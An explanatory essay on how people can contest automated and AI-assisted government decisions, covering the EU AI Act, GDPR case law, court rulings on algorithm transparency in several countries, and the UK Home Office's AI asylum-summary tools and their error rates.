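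A tool can avoid the Act's rules for high-risk systems in two ways. First, the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A tool built like the Dutch welfare system Avola would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply. Second, a supplier can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. This exception never covers systems that profile people.

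Interview summaries will be a hard case for the exception. The supplier could call a summary preparation for the caseworker's assessment, and the applicant could answer that the choice of which threats to mention materially influences the result. The applicant seems to have the better argument where the caseworker reads the summary instead of the transcript, but the supplier is the first to assess whether the exception applies.

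Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system's output. Other provisions require the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell applicants that the system is helping to decide their case. None of these provisions entitles an applicant to a fresh decision by a person.

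Article 14(5) adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For migration, border control and asylum, however, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate. The waiver removes the second check where an error could do great harm, since a refugee can lose their status over a false match, as the two sisters in Canada did. Even without a waiver, the rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary one-to-one photo comparison.

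Suppliers and authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but the entries for migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. An applicant's lawyer therefore cannot use the database to find out which tool an asylum office runs.

When an authority bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives the affected person the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU or national law can restrict the right. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require proof that automation alone was responsible. If the explanation shows that the caseworker saw the tool's score first and read little else, the person could then use it as evidence for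 a claim to human review under SCHUFA.

### When the AI Act's rights begin

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the duties on human oversight and on informing applicants.

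So Article 86 is in force, but the category it depends on is not. An applicant could argue that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right if they had wanted to. The authority would reply that the list has no legal effect until the classification rule applies. The authority's reading is probably stronger, so applicants should not rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

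They may have to wait longer where an authority already uses the tool. The Act applies to high-risk systems that entered service before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. But suppliers and authorities must bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. This transition covers the whole Act, so it seems to delay the duty to explain as well.

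The date of the first unit determines whether a model benefits from the transition. If a supplier sold one copy of a model in 2026, an asylum office could install another copy of the same unchanged model in 2029 and still benefit. A new design that first enters service in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Suppliers update language models often, so there may be disputes about which updates are significant changes in design. AI components of the EU's large migration databases that entered service before 2 August 2027 have a separate deadline at the end of 2030.

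Two Bulgarian cases could clarify Article 86, although neither concerns asylum. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes C-806/24, in which a telecoms company is pursuing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86, and the Sofia District Court has sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice.

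The same Bulgarian court referred C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending, with ten questions. One is whether a national court may ask about provisions that do not yet apply. Another is whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects, which could matter to someone still affected by an older refusal.

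In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) described both cases as before the Court. Smith thought that neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The Court may also decline to answer, as it did in *Case C-502/25, Yettel Bulgaria II* (2026), a separate reference from the same Bulgarian court. It found that request manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

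### Three outputs under four regimes

The table applies each set of rules to an adverse decision that a caseworker signed. The entries for summaries are the least certain.

| Rules | Risk score | Proposed action | Generated summary | What the applicant can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if officials draw strongly on it and the effect is significant | Covered on the same test, most clearly if officials almost always accept it | Probably outside, unless it evaluates the applicant and largely determines the result | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision |
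| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Covered if no official was meaningfully involved, with profiling a factor to consider | Covered if the official merely clicks to accept | Arguable if the official read nothing else | The same rights, and information about the decision |
| Canada's Directive | Covered | Covered | Probably covered if it helps an official assess the case | Notice above the lowest level and information about ways to challenge the decision, but no free-standing right to a new one |
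| EU AI Act | High-risk if an AI system assesses the risk an applicant poses | High-risk if an AI system helps examine an asylum, visa or residence application | High-risk unless the preparatory-task exception applies | An explanation of the tool's role, probably from 2 December 2027, or as late as 2 August 2030 for tools already in use |

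## Obtaining an explanation that can be argued with

An authority can explain a refusal truthfully and still give the applicant nothing to argue with. "Our system assessed your circumstances against the criteria" is true of almost every refusal. To find an error, an applicant may need to know what data about them the authority used, what rule or model it applied to the data, and how the output affected the official's decision.

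### One refused claim

Suppose Elena claims a housing benefit for people whose monthly income is no more than €1,500. A program checks her claim and recommends refusal, and a caseworker signs the letter. The authority has recorded her income as €1,700, but €100 of that is a colleague's overtime, which her employer reported under her name. The law requires the authority to subtract childcare costs. Elena pays €150 a month, but the programmers left that deduction out. Her income should therefore count as €1,450, and she qualifies. The law also lets caseworkers make exceptions for hardship, but Elena's caseworker never considered one because she thought the program's result was final.

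| What Elena receives | The error she can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The data about her | The €100 that she never earned | The missing deduction and the caseworker's mistake |
| The rule the program applied | The missing childcare deduction | The false income and the caseworker's mistake |
| The part the output played | The caseworker's belief that she had no choice | Both errors in the calculation |

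Elena needs to see both her data and the rule, because she qualifies on income only if both errors are corrected. If she sees only her data, she can prove that the €100 is wrong, but her income is still over the limit at €1,600. Seeing only the rule would let her get the childcare deducted, which still leaves her over the limit at €1,550.

In an asylum case, the data might be a generated summary of the interview, and the rule would include the tool's prompts, which the Home Office has refused to disclose. The output's role in the decision depends on whether the caseworker also read the transcript. This role is often the hardest of the three to establish, because the authority may never have recorded it.

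### Advice for next time

The authority might tell Elena, "Had your income been €200 lower, you would have qualified." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Such explanations are popular because they are easy to understand and produce. Software can try inputs close to the real ones until the result changes, so nobody has to work out how the model operates.

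The sentence about €200 is true, since the program would have approved an income of €1,500, but it would also be true if Elena really earned €1,700. It describes how the program treats the income figure on file, so it cannot show that the figure is false, and it doesn't include the figure itself.

A better counterfactual can expose a false record. Huang and Grote imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her the debt-to-income ratio at which it would have approved the loan, she could work out that hers was already lower. But many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and the bank might give her a different one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to check its records.

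The €200 sentence works better as recourse, which is advice on how to succeed with the next claim rather than how to challenge the refusal. If Elena followed that advice, she might cut her working hours and give up €200 a month to get a benefit the authority already owed her.

Recourse and contestation also tend to require different facts. Someone seeking a better result needs to know what they can change, whereas someone alleging discrimination often needs to know about things they can't change, such as race or sex. Huang and Grote point out that a hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination, she would have to test combinations of traits as well as each trait alone, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits.

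An authority that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick the one least likely to cause it trouble, which philosophers call explanation hacking. This is hard to prove because the authority doesn't have to lie.

### Evidence that this decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out formally what an applicant has to show. The decision-maker wants to know a fact *y* but can't observe it. For example, *y* might be whether a borrower will repay, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The person's true data are *x*, and *p(x)* is the real probability that *y* = 1 for people with those data. The decision-maker sets a threshold *τ* (tau) and should approve if *p(x)* > *τ*.

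In practice the decision-maker has only recorded data *x̃*, which may be wrong, and a model *p̂* that estimates the probability. It approves if *p̂(x̃)* exceeds the threshold *τ*. The decision is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from what the true probability *p(x)* would support, and "normatively contestable" if it differs from the true outcome *y*. If a lender refuses a reliable borrower because of a false debt record, its decision is probably contestable in both senses. If its data and estimates were right but the borrower would still have repaid, the decision is only normatively contestable.

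Counterfactual explanations don't establish either mistake. Suppose a model refuses one person and would approve another who is almost identical. If two people this similar should get the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the person it would approve. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore say the explanation reveals an error "somewhere" nearby, which isn't enough to overturn the decision. When the law sets a fixed limit, the explanation may not reveal even that, because lawmakers intended incomes of €1,500 and €1,501 to be treated differently.

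They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong and that correct data would have produced a different result. But relying on this proof means assuming that the model is otherwise right. Elena's program would refuse her even with the correct income, so she also has to show that its rule departs from the law.

Disagreement between equally good models can also be evidence. Developers who train a model on past cases make arbitrary choices, and other choices might have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but reached different results for some people. Suppose they train 100 such models, and 70 would refuse a particular applicant while 30 would approve him. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong about him. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that share, here 30%, as a lower bound on the chance that a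 model drawn from the group gets his case wrong.

This seems a good reason to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision. If refusal was right, the 30 models that would have approved him are wrong. Huang and Grote's standard fits this evidence better, since it requires only enough to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review. The method also cannot help Elena, whose program applies a fixed rule.

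Finally, a person can produce relevant facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Such facts are probably the most useful kind of evidence in asylum cases, where a medical report or a witness may answer a doubt about credibility even if nobody explains how the tool produced that doubt. But the model usually can't take account of a new fact, so the applicant has to persuade an official to consider it.

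Both papers also suggest letting people test a model with their own inputs. Elena could enter an income of €1,600 and childcare costs of €150. The law deducts the childcare costs, leaving €1,450, so the program should approve. If it refuses, she has found the missing deduction without seeing any code. But she would have to know about the childcare rule to think of this test. Authorities would also have to limit the number of tests, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

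Huang and Grote analyse only fully automated decisions. They acknowledge that a human decision-maker complicates the analysis, since an official may misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one. An applicant refused on a tool's advice must therefore prove more than either paper requires. Showing that the tool's output was wrong is not enough if the caseworker can plausibly say that she reached the same result independently.

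### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European ruling on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she was not creditworthy. It told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

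An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, was satisfied with what CK had received. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the court thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert added that she should also see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check all this.

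In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. On its own, this counterfactual explanation would leave her with the same problem as Elena. But the Court also confirmed that people can check the accuracy of their data under the general right of access, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. If the assessment used against CK differed from the one she received, the company had to explain the difference. Elena could use the general right to find the €100. She would find the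 missing deduction only if the explanation of the "principles" listed what the program subtracts from income.

The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company or authority making this argument must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires a regulator or court to weigh the interests in each case. This is a reasonable compromise, though it depends on the regulator or judge understanding the material well enough to notice what the applicant would have noticed.

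CK's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions under Article 22, though the AI Act's Article 86 should later reach some advisory tools.

### Dutch nitrogen and Italian teachers

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, which hears appeals against government decisions, dealt with a challenge by environmental campaigners to permits for livestock farms near protected nature reserves. The authorities had partly automated the process by relying on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen from a farm will settle on the surrounding land. The campaigners could see the results but could not properly check the choices, data and assumptions behind them.

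The court was concerned that this would put the two sides in unequal positions. Someone who can't examine a model's assumptions can hardly argue that they are wrong, while the authority can rely on the result as if it were a measurement. The court therefore required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and on its own initiative. Publication without a request is especially valuable to people without lawyers, who may not know what to ask for. But the ruling concerned a scientific model used in many permits, and publishing that model's assumptions would not reveal a false entry in one person's file.

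Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled on algorithms in April and December 2019. The education ministry had used one to assign teachers to schools, and some were sent to provinces far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences. In the April ruling, the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. It held that the teachers were entitled to know who had made the algorithm and how, how it reached results, what priorities it followed and which data it used, and that judges had to be able to review all of this.

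In December the court added that the formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, so that citizens and judges can understand it. It also rejected suppliers' claims to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires. The court was stricter on suppliers than the Court of Justice later was with Dun & Bradstreet, perhaps because a private lender's scoring method doesn't carry the authority of the state.

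That kind of translation would have helped Elena more than any of the other disclosures, because a plain list of the income rules would not have included childcare.

### Spain's electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable consumers a discount on their electricity bills. Since 2017, suppliers have checked applicants with BOSCO, a program belonging to the energy ministry. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports whether the person meets the requirements, usually without a reason. The supplier must follow the result. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, believed that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting widows and required consent from large families when the rules did not.

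Civio asked for the source code, but in February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access only to the technical specification and test results, and two courts upheld that decision. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property. It also warned that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses and reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had a disability or was a victim of gender-based violence.

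In September 2025, Spain's supreme court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's source code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It accepted that copyright protected the program but gave this little weight, because the state had created it for a public purpose and wasn't competing in a market. On security, the judges said that disclosing source code always carries some risk, and that if this were enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain any. They added that outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses and that Spain had published the code of its own Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

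The government's description of how BOSCO worked was not a substitute for the code. The judges reasoned that only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the program followed the law. Elena's case shows why a description is not enough, because officials might write that their program "calculates income in accordance with the regulations" and sincerely believe it.

Civio relied on Spain's freedom of information law, so it did not have to prove that Article 22 applied. But the ruling may not extend easily to advisory tools. The Tribunal Supremo stressed that BOSCO determined the result without giving reasons, and held only that transparency may "sometimes" require access to source code. An authority whose caseworkers write their own reasons will say that its tool is different. Applicants could reply that those reasons are of little use if the caseworker took the program's figures without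 checking them.

### Models that their makers cannot explain

BOSCO's code was useful because people had written the eligibility rules into it. The code for a model that learns from examples may contain only the instructions for training and running it, while what the model has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers that even its developers may be unable to interpret. An order like the Spanish one would therefore be more useful against a rule-based tool such as IPIC or the Dutch welfare program Avola than against a language model that summarises interviews.

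An applicant can still contest the output of a model that nobody can explain. If a summary omits a threat, they need both the summary and the transcript, and it matters little why the model left the threat out. For a photo match, they need the photographs and the error rates for people who look like them. A missing explanation is a bigger problem with a risk score, because there may be no document to compare it with. If the authority can't say which facts raised the score, a caseworker has little basis for relying on it to refuse someone.

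### Reasons that came later

A caseworker may see a tool's recommendation first and find her reasons afterwards. Her decision letter can then be accurate and still mislead the applicant about how she decided. A duty to give reasons, including the one English common law imposes in some cases, does not by itself prevent this. The applicant should ask for material from before the decision, such as the recommendation, the times the caseworker opened each document, and any notes she made before seeing the recommendation.

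If someone asks a language model why it left something out of a summary, it will usually produce a fluent answer, but that answer is new text and may not describe how the model produced the summary.

An explanation can also discourage someone from objecting without telling them anything useful. CK received a reassuring score and a statement about equal weighting, neither of which explained the refusal. It is uncertain how often explanations mislead people in this way. Adding an explanation did not change how much the Dutch police officers described earlier trusted the advice, but that advice was meant for them, and an applicant with no other information may be easier to convince.

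A practical way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it would have been the same if the decision were wrong. "Had your income been €200 lower" fails this test, but "We recorded your income as €1,700 and made no deductions" passes because Elena can check the recorded income and the lack of deductions against her payslips and the law.

### Who can use the source code

Source code would be almost useless to Elena on her own. The error is a missing instruction in a program that may run to thousands of lines, and she would need to know the benefit rules to notice it. Even a professional programmer might overlook it, and a lawyer who knew the rules might not be able to read the program.

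The code is far more useful to an organisation that can employ both. Civio argues in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that without transparency nobody can audit public algorithms or identify their errors. An ombudsman, a university or a court-appointed expert could also do this auditing. One check can benefit many people, since a program repeats its mistake in every similar case. The Tribunal Supremo made this point about BOSCO and noted that Spain had no independent authority checking that such programs worked properly.

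The usefulness of access to the code depends on its terms. The Tribunal Supremo suggested that the government could forbid Civio to circulate the code or require it to keep what it saw confidential. A ban on circulating the code would still let Civio warn widows about an error, but a broad duty of confidentiality might not. An organisation negotiating access should insist on being able to publish its findings.

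Individuals also need someone to connect those findings to their own case. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker, an adviser on their side who understands the law, the subject and the model and can decide which questions to put to it. This would be expensive, and free legal services already lack capacity. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees a cheaper possibility in using AI to translate technical records for courts and the public and to identify the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo also proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.

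The record of versions could matter a great deal to someone like Elena. If the authority added the childcare deduction in March without announcing it, a test of the program in April would not reveal that the deduction was missing when she was refused in February. An AI assistant might well spot the omission if she gave it the February code and the benefit rules, but she would have to confirm its answer, and confidentiality terms might forbid her to upload the code.

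Civio's dispute over the code lasted almost seven years, from its complaint in November 2018 to the ruling in September 2025. An applicant refused help with an electricity bill cannot wait that long for an explanation, and will usually do better to ask for the recorded data, a plain list of the rules applied to them and the caseworker's notes.

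## Correcting the evidence in an asylum case

In an asylum case, the recorded data are mostly the applicant's own words, which the caseworker weighs against country information. The authority holds the country information, and in Britain also writes much of it, so the applicant starts at a disadvantage.

An asylum applicant's account can contain errors or gaps before any software processes it. An interpreter may turn "they kept me" into "they stopped me". A survivor of torture may tell events out of order, or hold back the worst of them from a stranger. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, observed British interviews and audited files in late 2024 and early 2025 for its report *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026). The Home Office accepted seven of the report's ten recommendations in full. According to EIN, it only partly accepted those on interpreter training and on having a second person check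 more cases.

Legal help is scarce too. Free Movement, an immigration law website, lists the lack of legal aid lawyers as one cause of the appeals backlog. So applicants may have no one to read the transcript closely for them until after a refusal.

### The right to correct the interview record

An older parliamentary answer from the Home Office, *Refugees*, said that applicants receive an audio copy of the interview and a full verbatim transcript. A University of Birmingham pilot study, *Asylum interviews in the UK*, found that the transcript is sometimes only the caseworker's notes. In those cases, the recording is the only complete record. The Home Office's current staff guidance, *Asylum interviews*, has dropped the exceptions to audio recording, so a recording should normally exist.

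An applicant who finds a mistake should send a correction before the decision. The correction is more useful if it gives the question number, the interpreter's words, the applicant's actual words, and the time on the recording. A general complaint that "the interpreter was bad" gives the caseworker nothing to check.

Some people may have less time to correct their evidence. Right to Remain warns in *A major change to asylum interviews from 3 August 2026* that the Home Office can now refuse some people after an interview combined with registration, without a separate substantive interview. For them, the record made on arrival, including any mistakes, may be the only one.

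The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which governs claims made since 12 June 2026, requires authorities to make an audio recording of the interview and to keep a report or transcript. Applicants must have a chance to comment on mistranslations, misunderstandings and factual errors in the written record, at the end of the interview or within a set time before the decision. An interpreter must help where necessary. To help authorities prepare, the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) published its *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025), which covers recording systems and staff training.

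These rights cover the record of the interview, but not necessarily a summary that software makes from it. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that British applicants can correct the interview record but can't see the summary. The EU rules may leave a similar gap. If an authority used software to write the official report, the applicant should have a right to comment on it, because the report is the record. But if the authority kept the transcript as the record and gave the caseworker a summary as a working aid, the applicant could approve an accurate transcript without learning that the summary was wrong.

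### What the two British tools produce

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary of the claim. Asylum Policy Search (APS) works like a chatbot. It answers a caseworker's question by finding and summarising relevant material from the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to staff requests for research on a country. Open Rights Group reports that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. APS was already in live use when ACS went live on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament.

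An ACS summary can leave out or distort what the applicant said. Open Rights Group says in a policy paper that there are additional risks for people whose first language is not English, because much of the model's training data comes from English-language, Western sources. An APS answer that accurately reproduces a country note can still mislead the caseworker if the note is out of date. The Home Office tells caseworkers to open the full note instead of relying on the answer.

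A wrong APS answer is easier to rebut than a wrong ACS summary, because the Home Office publishes its country policy notes. An applicant can compare the refusal letter with the current note and newer reports. A badly framed question from the caseworker can also produce an accurate but irrelevant answer. A minister confirmed in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the Home Office logs every question and can audit them, so a representative requesting the applicant's data should also ask for the log.

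### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested ACS at two offices, in two eight-week rounds between May and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the ACS summaries in the first round and 45 in the second. Each round had a comparison group of 15 caseworkers who worked without them. The caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a reduction of 32%. This implies about 49 minutes per transcript, compared with about 72 without a summary. Ministers cite the time saved and also say that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth finds these statements hard to reconcile, because caseworkers would otherwise have spent those 23 minutes reading the transcript. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

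A caseworker can read 50 pages in 49 minutes, and people read faster when they already know the story. Several caseworkers said they used the summary as a refresher. But someone who reads quickly because they know the story is also more likely to miss a detail that the summary omitted.

Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The remaining summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said that, as a result, the summaries saved them little time.

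The survey percentages are less reliable than they look because only 26 caseworkers answered after the first round. The evaluators discarded the second survey because just six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics often quote the finding that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which is about six people.

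The Home Office also reported that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers used the department's usual quality assurance system to assess a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar proportion in each met the standard. They did not trace any of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already checked, but it provides little evidence about live use, in which caseworkers also receive the bad summaries.

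The pilot was also too small to detect a modest fall in quality. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases and passed 80% of them, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to nine percentage points between the groups. The actual sample was smaller, and the evaluation does not give its size. The evaluators also did not choose offices that represented the whole service.

Nobody interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision. But interviews are a poor way to find out, because an omission would influence a decision by keeping the caseworker from thinking of the missing fact.

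The evidence on APS has similar limits. Its users saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported getting enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that the answers represented the country notes accurately. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, Open Rights Group's legal opinion on both tools, objects that the Home Office measured users' confidence in APS, not how often it was wrong. Caseworkers could be confident in a wrong answer if they never opened the country note to check it.

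### Checks on live summaries

Once ACS was in use, Home Office specialists checked 203 of the summaries it produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth, who read some of the department's freedom of information replies, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a reported result. The 45 failures are 22% of the sample. If the specialists picked summaries at random, the true failure rate was probably between about 17% and 28%, but the Home Office has not explained how it chose them, so the uncertainty is larger.

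Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review. Specialists examined 56 at that stage, and 30 failed. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that 22% of the sample was unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second. If the second review is more reliable, 15% may be the better estimate.

Both figures are higher than the 9% from the pilot, but the pilot used a different standard. Specialists then removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. A live summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores two or below for consistency with the facts. Specialists also score its relevance, including whether it leaves out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a poor relevance score cannot make it fail. So the 22% may include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful,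 and may exclude accurate ones that left out an important fact, such as a death threat.

Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries. It assumes there were roughly 70,000 summaries over the four months, based on a Home Office average of 17,515 cases a month. The number of summaries may be much lower, because Britain receives about 111,000 asylum claims a year and not every case produces a new interview summary. If there were 35,000, the specialists checked about 0.6%.

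If the 22% rate held for 1,000 summaries, about 222 would fail the Home Office's own test. A 0.3% check would cover three of them and find fewer than one failure on average, with a 47% chance that all three would pass. A 0.6% check would find between one and two failures on average. A sample of 203 is large enough to show that the tool often fails, but with checks this small, almost every applicant with a faulty summary depends on someone other than the checkers to notice the error.

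The Home Office's position is that caseworkers will notice errors in the tools' output. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted. This is a safeguard if caseworkers have time to follow it. However, Open Rights Group found no requirement to check the tools' output against the source, and a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

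Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports about summaries in four months. If even 15% of 35,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers would have had more than 5,000 to report. Most who noticed a fault probably corrected it in their heads without reporting it, or didn't know about the inbox. They may also have noticed very few faults.

The department did not accept the case for an independent audit, saying the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". By then, however, it was using both tools throughout the asylum service. Its reason would have justified waiting if this had been a small trial. Norris had told parliament in April that specialists were still testing APS. In August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that this testing had stopped.

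It is unclear whether the time savings have continued outside the pilots. According to EIN, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Changes in policy, staffing or the mix of cases could explain these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed the work, but the claim of greater efficiency needs new evidence.

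### One missing detention

Tesfay, an invented applicant from Eritrea, tells his interviewer that soldiers detained him twice. In 2021 they held him for nine days because he had avoided military service. In May 2023 they held him for eleven days after a neighbour reported his Pentecostal prayer group. He mentions the 2023 detention only on page 38 of the transcript, when the interviewer asks about a scar on his hand. ACS produces a clear, accurate summary of the 2021 detention but leaves out the 2023 one.

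The caseworker reads the summary first. She asks APS how Eritrea treats people who avoid military service, but has no reason to ask about Pentecostals, so she also misses the country information about them. When she then reads the transcript, she is already sure she knows the story and overlooks page 38. Her letter refuses the claim because Tesfay lived at home for two years after his release without further trouble.

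| Stage | Who could catch the omission | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the transcript | Tesfay or his adviser | The transcript is correct |
| Sampling summaries | A Home Office specialist | Specialists check very few, and an omission alone may not count as a failure |
| Reading the file | The caseworker | She already thinks she knows the story, and in the pilot version the summary gave no page references |
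| Searching country information | The caseworker | Her question reflects the summary |
| Checking the decision | A quality reviewer | The check asks whether she considered the documents, not whether the summary was complete |
| Reading the refusal | Tesfay | He sees the mistake, but now has to appeal |

Tesfay cannot correct a summary he hasn't seen, but he can make it less important. Soon after the interview, he or his adviser could send the Home Office a one-page chronology of every arrest, threat and injury, with the interview question number for each. The caseworker would then have an accurate summary to compare with the generated one. The chronology is also a document submitted in support of the claim, so the quality check should cover it.

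If the Home Office refuses him anyway, page 38 is his best evidence. It proves that he described the second detention before the refusal, so the Home Office can't plausibly suggest that he invented it for the appeal. He should quote the answer and explain why it changes the result, because the second detention gives him another reason to fear return and shows that soldiers were still interested in him in 2023.

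He could also use data protection law, which lets people ask an authority to correct or complete their personal data. The legal opinion warns that the Home Office may breach that law if it doesn't let applicants correct their summaries. According to EIN, the opinion also argues that the secrecy may breach procedural fairness, an argument he could raise in a judicial review.

### Dialect and phone reports in Germany

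Tesfay can prove the error from his own transcript. But when software produces new evidence about an applicant, such as an estimate of their age or where they grew up, the applicant may have nothing comparable to prove it wrong.

Germany's migration office has used dialect recognition since 2017, mainly for people who arrive without papers. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates, in percentages, which dialects the recording resembles. The office treats the result as an indication of origin, not proof, but a result that contradicts the applicant's account can make a caseworker doubt the rest of it.

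A fairly accurate program can still be wrong most of the time when it contradicts someone. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian, and 900 of them are telling the truth. The program recognises a Syrian dialect in 85% of the real Syrians and in 10% of the others. It will contradict 135 people who told the truth and 90 who did not, so 60% of its contradictions will be mistaken. An applicant should ask how often the program is wrong when it contradicts a claim, as well as how accurate it is overall.

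The best rebuttal is usually a detailed account of the applicant's life, because a dialect suggests where someone learned to speak, which may not be their country of nationality. A Syrian whose mother was Iraqi and who spent his teens in Jordan may well have a mixed accent. He can name his schools and neighbourhoods, and a linguist who knows the dialects can listen to the recording. For comparison, the UK Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026) gives separate instructions for cases with a full report that strongly contradicts the claimed nationality and cases with only a preliminary report. A percentage from a short recording surely deserves no more weight than a preliminary report.

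The German office also extracts data from phones and uses software to report details such as the countries a person called, the languages they used in messages and the phone's recorded locations. This report can be misleading if the phone was bought second-hand or the applicant has a large family abroad. The applicant should ask for the dates behind each chart. If, for example, most of the calls to Turkey were made in the months before he bought the phone, the report describes the previous owner.

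Germany's Federal Administrative Court limited phone searches in asylum cases in February 2023. An Afghan woman had no passport but had given the office other Afghan documents. The court ruled that the analysis of her phone's data was unlawful because officials had ordered it when she registered, before considering whether those documents or other less intrusive checks could establish her identity. An applicant can use the same reasoning by listing steps the office could have taken first, such as checking a marriage certificate or asking an interpreter about the applicant's home town. Parliament has since changed the rules on phone searches, so a representative needs to check the current wording.

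The ruling concerned whether the office could analyse the phone, not whether the report was accurate. An applicant may therefore need to argue both that officials should not have analysed the phone and that the analysis got the facts wrong.

### Age estimates from a photograph

A seventeen-year-old at the British border may soon have to rebut a software estimate of his age. When someone claims to be a child, current policy allows officers to treat him as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" he is significantly over 18. The Home Office says officers will use the software to test their own judgement, and that it won't replace them.

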